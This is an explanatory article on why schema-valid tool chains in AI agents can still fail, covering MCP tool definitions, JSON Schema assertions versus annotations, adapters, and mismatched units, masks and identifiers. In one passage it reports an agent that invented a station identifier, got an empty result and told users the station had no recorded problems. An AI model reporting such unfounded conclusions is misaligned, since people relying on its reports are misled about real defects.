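# Semantic ambiguity in tool interfaces for AI agents: why type-valid schemas still produce failed compositions

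## How agents chain tools and what a schema checks

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose what to do next. The model by itself only produces output such as text, so it needs tools to look up a flight, edit a file or measure something in a photograph. Tools are functions that other software runs when the model calls them. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the fields, types and shapes that the tool accepts or returns. Larger tasks usually require chaining several tools, so that the output of one becomes the input of another. This is called composition.

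A schema lets software confirm that a value has the right type and shape, but not that two tools take the value to mean the same thing. Data are schema-valid when they pass every check the schema states. Every step of a composition can be schema-valid while one tool misinterprets another's values, which is called a semantic mismatch. A mismatch may produce a wrong result without any error message (a silent error). Where a mismatch can get through depends on who checks what, and when.

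### How a server presents a tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that servers use to offer tools to AI applications. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main MCP development kits when the current revision was released on 28 July 2026. The maintainers are aiming to release the next revision on 30 March 2027, according to the Model Context Protocol blog.

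The server is the program that offers the tools. The client is the part of the AI application that sends the model's requests to the server and returns the answers to the model. The client and server exchange messages in JSON, a text format for data made up of numbers, strings, true/false values, nulls, arrays (ordered lists) and objects (sets of named fields).

Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool definition contains a name, a description, an input schema and, if the server's developer chooses to write one, an output schema. Both schemas use JSON Schema, a separate standard for describing JSON data. Here are two invented tools. One finds an object in a photograph:

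```json
{
  "name": "find_object",
  "description": "Find an object in a photograph",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "image": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^img_[0-9]+$" },
      "label": { "type": "string", "description": "What to look for" }
    },
    "required": ["image", "label"]
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "box": {
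        "type": "array",
        "items": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0 },
        "minItems": 4, "maxItems": 4,
        "description": "Bounding box of the object"
      },
      "score": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 1 }
    },
    "required": ["box", "score"]
  }
}
```

The other cuts a rectangle out of a photograph:

```json
{
  "name": "crop_image",
  "description": "Cut a rectangle out of a photograph",
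  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "image": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^img_[0-9]+$" },
      "box": {
        "type": "array",
        "items": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0 },
        "minItems": 4, "maxItems": 4,
        "description": "Area to keep"
      },
      "format": { "enum": ["png", "jpeg"] }
    },
    "required": ["image", "box"]
  }
}
```

`crop_image` returns a picture and has no output schema, which MCP permits. An MCP tool result has a `content` field for text, images, audio and files, and may also have a `structuredContent` field for a JSON value. If the tool has an output schema, that value must conform to it.

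### One task, step by step

Suppose a user uploads a photograph, which the application stores as `img_4821`, and asks for a picture of the dog alone.

1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server answers with the two definitions, and the client puts them into the model's context, the material that the model has before it when it writes.
2. The model picks `find_object` and writes the arguments `{"image": "img_4821", "label": "dog"}`. The client sends them on in a `tools/call` request.
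3. The server checks the arguments against the input schema, runs the detector and returns `{"box": [120, 80, 360, 400], "score": 0.94}` as structured content. The specification advises it to repeat the same JSON as text.
4. The client adds the result to the model's context.
5. The model writes a call to `crop_image` with the arguments `{"image": "img_4821", "box": [120, 80, 360, 400], "format": "png"}`. It has copied the four numbers across. Nothing in the new message records that they came from `find_object`.
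6. The server checks these arguments, crops the photograph and returns the image, which the client shows to the user.

Step 4 varies between clients because the specification leaves open which parts of a result the client forwards to the model. *Structured Content vs Content*, a survey of MCP clients, found ten that forward only the `content` field, four that prefer the structured value and drop the text, and four that forward both. A companion survey of 22 popular servers, also titled *Structured Content vs Content*, found 18 that send only `content`, ten of which turn their data into prose or similar rendered text. A user's bug report, *MCP tool results containing only structuredContent are silently dropped*, describes the coding application Cursor discarding results when a server sends only structured content. According to the same report, the MCP maintainers in May 2026 deferred a proposal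 to clarify the matter.

For many real pairs of tools, the model works from text and doesn't use the output schema. Datalayer's *Results*, the documentation of a server for Jupyter notebooks, describes, for example, a tool that used to return a tab-separated table. Agents split the text on the tabs to get a field, so when the columns moved, the agent read a different column and continued without an error.

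Some agents avoid the copying in step 5. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* warns that models may make more mistakes when they copy large documents or complex data between calls, and proposes that the agent write a program that calls the tools. Cloudflare's *Code Mode* makes the case on cost: in the ordinary loop each output passes through the neural network just so that the model can copy it into the next call. As code, the dog task takes two lines:

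```python
found = find_object(image="img_4821", label="dog")
crop = crop_image(image="img_4821", box=found["box"])
```

This eliminates copying errors. But the model now commits to passing one tool's box to the other before reading any values, based only on the names, descriptions and schemas.

### What JSON Schema validation tests

Validation checks only whether a given piece of JSON satisfies a given schema. *JSON Schema* (Wright, Andrews and colleagues, 2022), the core document of the standard's 2020-12 version, distinguishes assertion keywords from annotation keywords. Data can fail validation because of an assertion but not because of an annotation, which attaches information that an application may use as it likes. *JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2022) lists the assertions of that version. The table shows the main ones, each with a value that would fail in the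 dog task.

| Keywords | Condition for passing | Fails in the example |
|---|---|---|
| `type` | The value has the stated type: null, boolean, object, array, number, string or integer | `"label": 7` |
| `required` | Every listed field is present | a `crop_image` call without `box` |
| `minimum`, `maximum`, `multipleOf` | The number lies within the bounds, or divides evenly | `"score": 1.4` |
| `enum`, `const` | The value equals one of the listed values | `"format": "gif"` |
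| `pattern`, `minLength`, `maxLength` | The string matches a regular expression (a formula for text), or its length is within the limits | `"image": "dog.png"` |
| `minItems`, `maxItems`, `uniqueItems` | The array has a permitted number of items, or no repeats | `"box": [120, 80, 360]` |

Schema authors can combine these tests. `oneOf` requires the data to match exactly one of several alternatives, and `if`/`then` makes one condition depend on another.

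The annotations include `title`, `description`, `default`, `examples` and `deprecated`, along with the keywords that name the media type and encoding of a string's contents. The `format` keyword can label a string as a date or an email address, but under the 2020-12 rules validators must not check it unless someone turns checking on. Keywords that the standard does not define also count as annotations, so adding `"units": "pixels"` to the `box` field gives human readers useful information but doesn't change which data an ordinary validator accepts.

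In the specification's own weather example, the output schema declares `temperature` as a number and adds the description "Temperature in celsius". Changing "celsius" to "fahrenheit" would not affect which results pass validation. Wright, Andrews and Hutton acknowledge this limit in the standard. They write that structural validation may not be enough for an application to use certain values correctly, and they recommend that the application do its own semantic validation.

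*Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (Caldeira, 2026) demonstrates the benefit of moving a rule from a schema's descriptions into an assertion. Caldeira built a fictitious bank-transfer tool that rejects any transfer above $10,000 without an approval code, and published it under two schemas. One mentioned the rule only in its descriptions, while the other stated it with `if`/`then`. He tested both with the same call, a $12,500 transfer without the code. Under the descriptive schema, the call passed validation but the bank's ledger rejected it, and the agent received only the message "transfer rejected", which did not identify the missing code. Under the strict schema, validation rejected the call and identified the missing field. The agent then copied the code from the user's prompt, and the retry succeeded.

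Caldeira deliberately withheld the code from the first call because a capable model often includes it unprompted. The demonstration therefore illustrates a mechanism but does not measure a rate of improvement. The rule also suits a schema unusually well because it concerns the presence of one field and the size of another, both of which are visible in the arguments of a single call.

### Who validates, and when

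The MCP specification marks obligations with "MUST" and recommendations with "SHOULD". Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires clients and servers to check that the schemas themselves are well formed before any call takes place. The server must then validate the inputs to each call and, if the tool has an output schema, return structured content that conforms to it. The client *should* validate that content, but a client that skips the check still complies with the protocol.

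When an argument fails a check, such as a date in the wrong format or a number out of range, the server reports a tool execution error inside the result. The client should pass this error to the model, which can then correct the arguments and try again. An unknown tool name or a malformed request instead produces a protocol error, which is harder for a model to fix, according to the specification. Larger installations may put a gateway between client and server. Caldeira points out that validation can run at the gateway, the server, or both, although the gateway in his demonstration only forwards the calls.

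Each of these checks compares one piece of JSON with one schema. In the dog task, the `box` value goes through up to three checks. The server must make it conform before sending it, the client may check it on arrival, and the server checks it again as an argument of `crop_image`.

### Output schemas in the current revision

Output schemas were a late addition to MCP, whose change log lists structured tool output as new in the 18 June 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The 25 November revision made JSON Schema 2020-12 the default version for schemas that don't specify one (Model Context Protocol, 2025). But the protocol still permitted only a small part of that standard. A tool's schemas could use `type`, `properties` and `required` at the top level and little else, and every structured result had to be an object.

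McBride and Hungerford (2026), in *Tools inputSchema & outputSchema Conform to JSON Schema 2020-12*, proposed lifting these limits. They noted that a weather tool could not return a list of hourly forecasts directly and had to wrap it in an object. FastMCP, a popular Python kit for building servers, had added its own code for wrapping and unwrapping, which led to bugs. In one, a single schema without an object at its root broke every tool on a server. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists their proposal among the changes in the July 2026 revision. An output schema may now use any 2020-12 keyword and describe any JSON value, including a bare array or number. An input schema may also use any of these keywords, but its root must still be an object because tool arguments are always objects. Output schemas remain optional. Older clients may reject a structured result that is not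 an object, so McBride and Hungerford require servers that return such a result to send a text copy too.

The revision therefore lets a developer specify each tool in much more detail, but neither its rules for tools nor its rules for JSON Schema call for comparing one tool's output schema with the next tool's input schema. The server can't make that comparison, because the July revision made the protocol stateless. A server handles each request independently and must not infer anything from earlier ones, and the two tools may belong to different servers. A JSON Schema validator can't make the comparison either, because a validation keyword may accept or reject an input only on the basis of the schema and the input itself, not where the input came from. Dusseault, Wright and Andrews (2026) state this rule explicitly in *JSON Schema*, an early draft that does not yet replace version 2020-12.

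That leaves the client and the model. The client holds both definitions, but the specification gives it no such duty. The specification's guidance on tools that keep state explicitly assigns the job to the model. In its example, one tool creates a shopping basket and returns a `basket_id`, another adds an item to the basket, and "the model is responsible for carrying" the identifier forward. The protocol treats the identifier as an ordinary string in one message and an ordinary argument in a later one.

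A client developer could still write the missing comparison. Dusseault and her co-authors treat a schema as describing a set of JSON documents, so the comparison would check whether the input schema allows every value that the output schema allows. The dog task would pass, because the two `box` fields agree in type, length and lower bound. They would still agree if `find_object` gave the corners of the rectangle and `crop_image` expected one corner, a width and a height.

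## Why matching types do not guarantee matching meanings

A comparison of the two schemas can't detect the difference between the box formats, and the reason has nothing to do with boxes. It applies equally to money, temperatures and dates. Suppose an agent passes the output of tool A to tool B unchanged. The argument then goes as follows:

1. A schema defines a set of permitted JSON values. Call the set that A's output schema permits OUT, and the set that B's input schema permits IN.
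2. Each tool also has an interpretation, a map from values to what they stand for. Write `a(v)` for what the value `v` stands for when A returns it, and `b(v)` for what B takes it to stand for.
3. If IN contains every value in OUT, B will accept everything that A returns.
4. The composition is correct only if `a(v)` and `b(v)` agree on everything that B relies on.
5. The schemas determine OUT and IN, but they don't determine `a` and `b`.
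6. Therefore B can accept every output of A while the composition is wrong.

Premise 4 doesn't require full agreement on meaning. The box from `find_object` marks where the dog is, while `crop_image` treats a box as the area to keep. The crop is still correct as long as both tools locate the rectangle in the same way, because `crop_image` doesn't depend on what is inside it.

Premise 5 holds even when a schema's descriptions state the interpretation, because descriptions are annotations and don't change OUT or IN. A person or a language model may still read the descriptions.

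*Model Context Protocol for Vision Systems* (Tiwari, Bhalla and Prasad, 2025), an audit of 91 MCP servers for computer vision, defines compatibility as a function that takes two tools' schemas and returns 0 or 1 based on both structure and meaning. The paper presents this function as part of how MCP works, but the specification contains no such function. A function of two schemas can use only the meaning those schemas contain, and the paper itself notes that MCP schemas lack the semantic constraints needed to distinguish fields that share a name.

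### Cents and dollars

Take an invented tool, `order_total`, which looks up an order and returns `{"amount": 4200}`. Its developer counts in cents, so the order cost $42. The agent passes the object to `issue_refund`, whose developer works in dollars. Both tools use the same schema for it:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "amount": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0 }
  },
  "required": ["amount"]
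}
```

The validator finds a non-negative number in the `amount` field and accepts the call. The customer receives $4,200, and no component reports an error.

A better validator wouldn't help. Another shop's `order_total` could have the same schema but be in dollars. For a $4,200 order there, the tool would return the same `{"amount": 4200}`, and the refund would be right. The draft standard by Dusseault and colleagues requires a given schema to produce identical results for equal JSON inputs, so any validator that blocks the wrong refund would also block the right one.

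Adding `"maximum": 1000` to the refund tool's schema would stop this particular call, but a $9.50 order would still produce a refund of $950, because a bound blocks a misread value only when that value is out of range.

Examples in MCP's documentation could lead to the same mistake. The weather tool in the Model Context Protocol specification returns the number 22.5, and its schema mentions Celsius only in a description. Another example in the same document reports 72°F. A tool designed for Fahrenheit input would accept 22.5 and process a mild temperature as one well below freezing. Model Context Protocol's *Structured Output*, a page for Python developers, explains that a function's return type becomes its output schema. Its example function returns `int`, and the phrase "whole degrees Celsius" is in the function's comment, outside the type that generates the schema.

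### What an adapter can repair

An adapter is code that converts A's output into the form and convention that B expects. In the notation above, it is a function `g` from OUT to IN that satisfies

`b(g(v)) = a(v)`

for every `v` in OUT, at least in the respects that B relies on. B's reading of the converted value must equal A's reading of the original. Passing the value along unchanged amounts to using `g(v) = v`, which is correct only when the interpretations already agree.

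The refund amount can be converted exactly with `g(v) = v / 100`, and differences between box formats can often be fixed with similar arithmetic. The result must also lie in IN. If `issue_refund` accepted only whole dollars, no permitted value would represent $42.50, and the adapter would work for some orders and fail for others.

Sometimes a correct value exists but the adapter lacks the information to find it. Suppose `order_total` returns an amount in the smallest unit of the customer's currency but doesn't return the currency. Then 4200 means $42 on one order and ¥4,200 on another, since the yen has no smaller unit in use. No function of `v` alone can be right for both. The adapter also needs the currency, and an exchange rate if the refund tool pays only in dollars. The client may be able to look these up.

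Some conversions permanently lose information. *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (Liskov and Wing, 1994) defines one that turns a stack, a collection that returns its newest item first, into a bag, a collection in no particular order. Stacks that hold the same items in different orders become the same bag, so a tool that receives the bag can't determine which item is newest, however well its developer understands both formats.

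In other cases, no conversion exists because the two things differ in kind. If the agent had called `stock_count` by mistake, `{"amount": 4200}` might stand for 4,200 umbrellas. No sum of money is the same thing as 4,200 umbrellas, so no `g(v)` satisfies the condition. An agent could multiply by a price, but that would compute the umbrellas' value, which is a different quantity from the count that `stock_count` returned.

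Loyalty points are harder to classify. Say a customer has 4,200 points and the shop redeems each for one cent. For an accounting tool that records what the shop owes its customers, the points convert to $42, and only the redemption rate is missing. They don't convert for `issue_refund`, because points a customer can spend in the shop are not money the customer has paid. So whether two things differ in kind depends partly on what B relies on.

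### Failures that resemble a semantic mismatch

A refund can go wrong in several other ways, which are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. For example, an adapter doesn't help if somebody has already refunded the order.

| Failure | Refund example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Schema violation | The agent sends `"amount": "42.00"`, a string | Validation |
| Unmet run-time precondition | The amount is right, but the shop has already refunded the order | A check against the current state of the order |
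| Wrong choice of tool | The agent issues store credit when the customer asked for money back | A comparison of the call with the request |
| Value wrong under any reading | `order_total` adds up the order incorrectly and returns 4300 | A comparison with the order itself |
| Semantic mismatch | `order_total` returns cents and `issue_refund` expects dollars | A comparison of the two interpretations |

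A call can violate its schema even when the model intended the right action. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) scores the same agent runs twice, once rejecting invalid calls and once executing the actions they decode to. With one heavily merged set of tools, Qwen3-30B-A3B's success rate was 69 percentage points higher when the decoded actions were executed. Calls under that design were typically rejected because a model used a tool's original name instead of the merged tool's name. In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) examined errors of both form and meaning, and found that schemas reduced interface misuse but not semantic misuse. Their evidence is weak because they tested only one local model, which completed no task under any condition.

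Schema-valid values can also be wrong under any reading. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models that turn customers' requests into structured orders. The strongest model, GPT-OSS 120B-fast, produced schema-valid output every time but was semantically correct in only 83.0% of cases, or 81.3% when the system enforced the schema. With enforcement, the much smaller Gemma-2-2B was also schema-valid every time but correct in only 2.0% of cases. These figures should not count as evidence about mismatches between tools, because an order for the wrong item is wrong however the receiving software interprets it.

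Preconditions give the most confusing borderline cases. MCP's specification includes an error for a departure date that is not in the future, and it advises servers to return an error when a call uses an expired shopping basket. In the basket case, the identifier refers to the same basket in both tools, but the basket no longer exists. The date case is less clear. Suppose that on 5 December 2026 one tool writes `10/12/2026` for 10 December, and the booking tool reads it as 12 October and rejects it as past. The error message describes an unmet precondition, but the cause is a semantic mismatch, and an agent that responds by picking a later date will book the wrong flight. The booking tool would also reject 11 December, which it would read as 12 November, but it would read 1 February 2027 as 2 January and book that day without returning an error.

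*SHIELDA* (2025), a catalogue of exceptions in agent workflows, uses the category "API semantic mismatch" for any response that is structurally valid but doesn't match the agent's intent. This is broader than the sense used here and can include choosing the wrong tool. In one example, a language model uses the function `np.abs` to get a vector's magnitude. The function returns the absolute value of each component, so the vector (3, −4) gives (3, 4) rather than its length, 5. The model chose the wrong function but did not misread the vector.

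*SHIELDA* also describes a search of the medical database PubMed for "papers from 2020" that returned publications from 2024 because of a misinterpreted date filter. If the tool treated 2020 as the earliest year to include, and the agent meant it as the only year, the failure was a semantic mismatch. If the tool instead dropped the filter, it was defective. Either cause could return papers from 2024, so telling them apart requires knowing how the tool treats the field.

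### Whether richer types solve the problem

In the cents example, `number` is a poor type for money. If developers give cents and dollars separate types, or add a `unit` field that each schema restricts to one permitted value, the bad refund becomes a schema violation. This approach can prevent many mismatches, though not all, and JSON Schema already has the keywords for it.

Labeling units works only if both developers do it and the label reaches the output. Model Context Protocol's documentation for Ruby developers shows a weather tool whose input includes `units`, limited to `celsius` or `fahrenheit`, but whose output declares `temperature` as a plain number. The caller can choose the unit, but the next tool receives the number without it. Both developers must also use the label to mean the same thing. If one writes `"unit": "dollars"` for US dollars and the other for Canadian dollars,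 the labels match but the refund is still wrong, by a smaller and less noticeable amount.

*Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (Ma, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests the limits of richer types. ComfyUI is a program in which people connect components into image-generation workflows, and its editor joins two components only if their type labels match. The label `CONTROL_NET` identifies a network that steers the picture with a guide image, but not the kind of guide image it needs. Ma and colleagues connected a network trained on depth maps to a drawing of edges. ComfyUI accepted and completed the workflow, but in the resulting picture nested boxes had replaced the subject.

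Their remedy, ComfyTy, adds the missing facts to the types, including the model family, the image dimensions and the kind of guide image. When Ma and colleagues put faults into official workflows, ComfyTy detected 66.4% of the confirmed faults, all of which ComfyUI's own validator had let through. It also raised no false alarms on 765 workflows known to be good. However, ComfyTy's guarantee holds only if each component's schema correctly describes what the component does. Somebody also has to write those schemas. Ma and colleagues supplied 147, while the ComfyUI registry lists about 5,700 packs of community components. ComfyTy does not address connections that fit by type but are not what the user intended.

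Behavioural specifications describe what a component does, as well as its types. Zaremski and Wing (1997), in *Specification Matching of Software Components*, distinguish matching signatures from matching specifications. A signature gives only the types of a function's inputs and result. Integer addition and subtraction have the same signature, and 31 of the 47 functions in the C language's mathematics library take one floating-point number and return another. A specification adds a precondition, which must hold before the call, and a postcondition, which the function guarantees afterwards.

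Suppose a programmer needs a function with specification Q and the library offers one with specification S. In what Zaremski and Wing call a plug-in match, S can stand in for Q if

`(Q_pre ⇒ S_pre) ∧ (S_post ⇒ Q_post)`

where `⇒` means "implies" and `∧` means "and". The library function must work in every situation that the programmer has in mind, and must guarantee at least as much as the programmer needs. For a chain of tools, one can let Q describe the supplier that B needs and check whether A fits. With a postcondition such as "`amount` is the order's price in dollars", the version of `order_total` that counts in cents would fail the test.

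Liskov and Wing also argue that matching signatures don't make one object type a safe replacement for another. Stacks and queues can both have `put` and `get` methods with identical signatures, so the usual type rules would let either replace the other. But a stack returns the newest item and a queue returns the oldest, so a program that expects one is unlikely to work with the other. They therefore require that any property provable of the original type also hold for its replacement.

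Proofs of this sort take a lot of work. Of the 11 main matches that Zaremski and Wing proved by computer, seven needed human help. A more basic limit is that the proofs work only with symbols. The postcondition "`amount = price(order)`" implies an identical condition in the query even if `price` is in a different unit there. Zaremski and Wing avoid this problem because their query and library specifications share one set of definitions, a "trait", which fixes the meaning of terms such as `size` and `last`. When they match whole modules, a person has to state by hand which types and functions correspond. They also warn that components with matching specifications may still fail to work together, for instance because they communicate with their surroundings differently.

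A richer type or specification prevents a mismatch only as far as both sides share its meaning. That shared meaning can come from outside the types. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) builds long computer tasks by feeding the result of one task into another. It scores a possible connection 1 if both ends refer to the same type of entity, but only 0.4 if they share just a general type such as integer or text. Because a type match alone is not enough, it also requires that both ends use the same database column or that the tables holding their columns be within two links of each other. This works because all the tasks use a common database layout, which identifies what each value is about. Two MCP tools from unrelated developers usually have no such common reference unless their developers adopt one.

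## Role: what a value stands for

A value's role is what it stands for in the task, such as the price of an order or the address of a customer. In the refund example, 4200 cents and 42 dollars have the same role because both are the price of the order. They differ only in unit. The umbrella count has a different role, even though it arrives in the same `amount` field.

A value's role is distinct from its type, field name and modality (the kind of data it carries, such as a colour image or text). Two values can match in all three and still have different roles. One role can also appear in several modalities. For example, an agent can pick out the same dog with a region of pixels or with the words "the dog on the left".

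### One field, three kinds of mask

A mask is an image, usually black and white, that marks a region of a photograph. Tiwari and colleagues point out that a field called `mask` may hold a salient region, a segmented object or a region the user drew. All three can have the same file format and dimensions.

A segmentation tool traces the visible boundary of a particular object. A saliency detector marks whatever stands out, which depends on who is looking. *Revisiting Salient Object Detection from an Observer-Centric Perspective* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that in a photograph of bread and a laptop, a hungry person may notice the bread first, while someone about to send an email may notice the laptop. Most detectors nevertheless take only the image as input, and most of the field's datasets supply one correct mask per image. A user's mask usually gives only a rough outline of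 the target, according to *HarmonPaint* (2025), which presents a method for filling in parts of images.

Suppose a 1,000-by-800-pixel photograph shows a dog and a red ball on a lawn. An agent passes each kind of mask to two tools. One measures how much of the picture the dog fills, and the other removes the dog and paints in the background. The figures are invented.

| Source of the mask | White pixels | Measured size of the dog | Result of the removal |
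|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Dog: 96,000 | 12% of the picture (correct) | The dog disappears, but its shadow may remain |
| Saliency detection | Dog and ball: 110,000 | 13.75% | The dog and the ball disappear |
| User's loop | Dog and nearby grass: 140,000 | 17.5% | The dog disappears, and the tool repaints some grass |

None of these calls returns an error. The user's loop gives the worst measurement but a perfectly good removal.

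Shimosato and Ukita (2024), in *Inpainting-Driven Mask Optimization for Object Removal*, measured how much a removal tool depends on the edge of the mask. They pasted people into photographs, removed them with masks of different sizes and compared the results with the originals. When the mask covered 10–20% of the picture, the exact mask scored 24.8 on PSNR, a standard similarity measure (higher is better). Growing the mask by two pixels reduced the score only to 24.4, but shrinking it by two pixels reduced it to 18.0, because a rim of the person stayed in the picture. A mask that extends slightly past the object can therefore work well for removal but be slightly inaccurate for measuring the object.

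No adapter can turn the saliency mask into the dog mask, because nothing in the saliency mask indicates which white pixels belong to the ball. A client that still has the photograph could instead run a segmentation tool on it to make a new mask. Testing can easily miss the problem, because both tools may return nearly the same mask if the dog is alone in the picture.

Some differences in role do have an exact conversion. Google Cloud's *Edit images* documents an interface to the Imagen 3 model with one setting for the source of the mask and another for the kind of edit. (Google planned to retire the model on 30 June 2026, according to a user's forum post, *Imagen-3.0-capability-001 retiring June 30* (2026).) To remove a dog in a photo, the mask must cover the dog, whereas to replace the background it must cover everything else. If an agent reuses the removal mask when the user wants the dog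 on a beach, the result could be a dog-shaped patch of beach on the original lawn. Swapping black and white in the mask fixes this, provided the adapter's developer knows that white marks the dog.

The image and the mask also don't specify which edit the user wants. Zhuang, Zeng and colleagues observe in *A Task is Worth One Word* (2023) that models trained to paint new objects tend to put one in the masked region, which makes them awkward to use for removing objects. Their model, PowerPaint, takes a separate learned prompt for each kind of task.

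### Addresses, identifiers, pointers and scores

The same confusion arises with text and records. Suppose a shop's `get_customer` tool returns the latest address a customer gave, and `send_invoice` expects the billing address. Both are strings in a field called `address`. The two addresses are the same for most customers, so the composition works until a customer has a parcel sent somewhere else, such as a holiday cottage. The client then has to look up the billing address, because it can't be derived from the cottage's address.

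An identifier's meaning depends on the registry that issued it. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a temperature sensor that is `TT-4201` to the process engineers, `%IW64` in the controller's program and `ReflowZone4` in the factory's production software. An agent without a table linking the names treats them as three sensors. An agent can also mistake two different stations for the same one, because `S1` is a milling machine in Chethan's aerospace configuration and a dispensing station in the pharmaceutical one.

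A wrong identifier can also produce a plausible answer. During development of Chethan's system, an agent looked up quality problems at a bonding station using an invented identifier, `BOND-1`, instead of the real one, `S4`. The query returned no rows, and the agent reported that the station had no recorded problems, although it had the highest rate of problem reports on the line that week. In an experiment with 72 tool calls, the model Qwen3-32B invented 43% of the identifiers when the tools accepted any string, and none when they accepted only identifiers from the plant's configuration. But that restriction would not stop an agent from sending the aerospace plant's `S1` to the pharmaceutical plant, where `S1` is also valid.

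A string may also be a pointer to some data rather than the data. If a search tool returns `report-q3.pdf` and a summarising tool accepts any text, the agent can pass on the file name and get a summary of the name instead of the file's contents. tianpan.co's *The Pointer Your Agent Mistook for a Value* lists similar mistakes by the model itself, such as describing an image from the words in its web address, or declaring two database rows different because their keys differ. The post gives no measurements of how often these mistakes happen. The adapter here has to fetch the data, which requires access to wherever they are stored.

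A high score can mean a good result or a bad one, depending on the metric. *Precise Object and Effect Removal with Adaptive Target-Aware Attention* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares object-removal tools using a score labelled "CLIP", after the image model that computes it. This score measures distance from the correct picture, so lower is better. Zhuang and colleagues report a "CLIP Score" that measures how well a picture fits a text description, so higher is better. An agent that applied the second convention to the first paper's results would choose BrushNet, the tool with the worst score. Reversing the sign would correct the ranking but would not make the two scores comparable, because they measure different things.

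### The ToolUniverse audit

Scientific databases contain many qualifiers that determine what a record stands for. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) examines how such information gets lost in ToolUniverse, a platform that gives agents access to scientific databases and software. Each resource has an API, the interface through which other programs query it, and ToolUniverse adds wrappers, functions that call the API on the agent's behalf. The paper's definition of a silent failure is much broader than a semantic mismatch. It covers any call that appears to succeed but returns insufficient information for the task, when nobody tells the agent or the user about the limitation.

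They sampled 63 resources and had an AI coding agent compare each one's documentation, website, API, wrappers, release notes and reported bugs to propose possible failures. A second agent then ran queries designed to trigger them. It ran four more queries if the first showed the failure and two more if it didn't. The coding agent judged the results. Two authors then checked 15 of the resources by hand, repeating the calls and reviewing the verdicts.

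Those 15 resources accounted for 198 test cases, of which 91 were confirmed failures. Of these failures, 52 were traced to APIs and 25 to wrappers, while three could not be attributed. The other 11 arose in the resources or in the agent's interpretation. Missing data or fields were the most common issue, with 38 occurrences, followed by problems with search, filtering and ranking, with 20. Only five occurrences were misinterpretations by the agent.

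Most of the audit therefore concerns absent information, not information with the wrong meaning. But in several cases a value survived and its role did not:

- ChIP-Atlas, a database of where proteins bind to DNA, files phospho-SMAD3 under SMAD3. The first is the protein with a phosphate group attached, and an agent that asks about it can receive results for the protein in general.
- CIViC, a database of genetic variants in cancer, distinguishes individual evidence items from assertions, which synthesise the evidence. The tool's output can merge the two, so an agent could count a conclusion as further evidence for itself.
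- The wrapper for BV-BRC, a database of microbes, omits the field that identifies the reference genome. The agent may then treat an ordinary genome as the reference.
- AMPSphere, a catalogue of antimicrobial peptides, lists a genome database as a habitat, alongside real habitats such as the human gut.
- Reactome, a database of biological pathways, identifies the same species as `9606` in one service and `48892` in another.

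A lookup table would repair the Reactome case exactly. For phospho-SMAD3, no adapter can recover the distinction from the name SMAD3 alone.

The agent can also misread a value's role even when the data preserve it. ChIP-Atlas reports a score equal to −10 × log₁₀(q), where a small q means strong statistical evidence. A score of 500 corresponds to a q of 10⁻⁵⁰, but the agent read it as a raw count. Information can also change on the way into a tool. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) describes code that fills in defaults and rewrites arguments after the model makes a call. This rewriting can change what the parameters mean, so that a call that satisfies the schema still runs the wrong operation.

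An AI agent proposed the 198 cases by looking for inconsistencies, so the sample consists of suspected failures. The 91 failures among them therefore don't give a failure rate, and Singh and colleagues warn against treating the proportion as typical. They also describe their choice of the 15 resources inconsistently, in one passage as random and in another as based on documented candidate failures that they could investigate.

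The split between APIs and wrappers is uncertain too. Singh and colleagues define a wrapper gap as a function that the API offers but no wrapper exposes. Yet their main example is an annotation function of the KEGG database that they say the API lacks. The audit is good evidence that qualifiers disappear between a database and an agent, but it offers little evidence about what happens when a second tool receives the result, because the test queries centred on individual resources.

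### How finely to divide roles

Like `mask`, the label `object_mask` can also be too coarse, because it leaves unclear whether the mask includes the object's shadow. Removing only the dog's own pixels can leave its shadow on the lawn, and *DORS* (2026) still reports this failure for a recent removal method. Zhao and colleagues therefore distinguish a mask of the object from a mask that also covers its shadow and reflections.

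They ran eight existing tools with both the object mask and the larger mask. On 163 pictures with precise masks, seven of the eight came closer to the true background with the larger mask. On another 343 pictures, for which the larger masks were coarse, all eight did better with the object mask. Their own tool, ObjectClear, takes only the object mask and finds the shadow itself. It outperformed the other eight on both sets. So whether two tools that share the label `object_mask` remove the dog properly depends on how the second one works.

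Finer distinctions are easy to find. *BeyondMasks* (2026), a benchmark for removing objects from videos, separates an object's shadows and reflections from the light it emits and from its physical effects on its surroundings. Google Cloud has a clothing tool whose masks can cover the garment alone, the garment and the person, or a detected box. A mask's precision can also matter. The image editor in *SmartBrush* (2022) follows a fine mask strictly and a coarse one loosely, and it may put the new object anywhere inside a box mask.

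No list of roles will suit every pair of tools, because the receiving tool determines which differences matter. With a short list, software would accept the saliency mask for measuring the dog. With a long list and exact label matching, it would reject the user's loop for removal, even though the loop works well for that task.

A better test is whether the first tool guarantees what the second one needs, the idea behind Zaremski and Wing's plug-in match. A basic removal tool needs a mask that covers the whole object, while a measuring tool needs one that covers the object and nothing else. An accurate segmentation meets both conditions, a loop drawn carefully around the object meets only the first, and a saliency mask guarantees neither. Developers would have to write these conditions down for each tool, which is more work than choosing a label.

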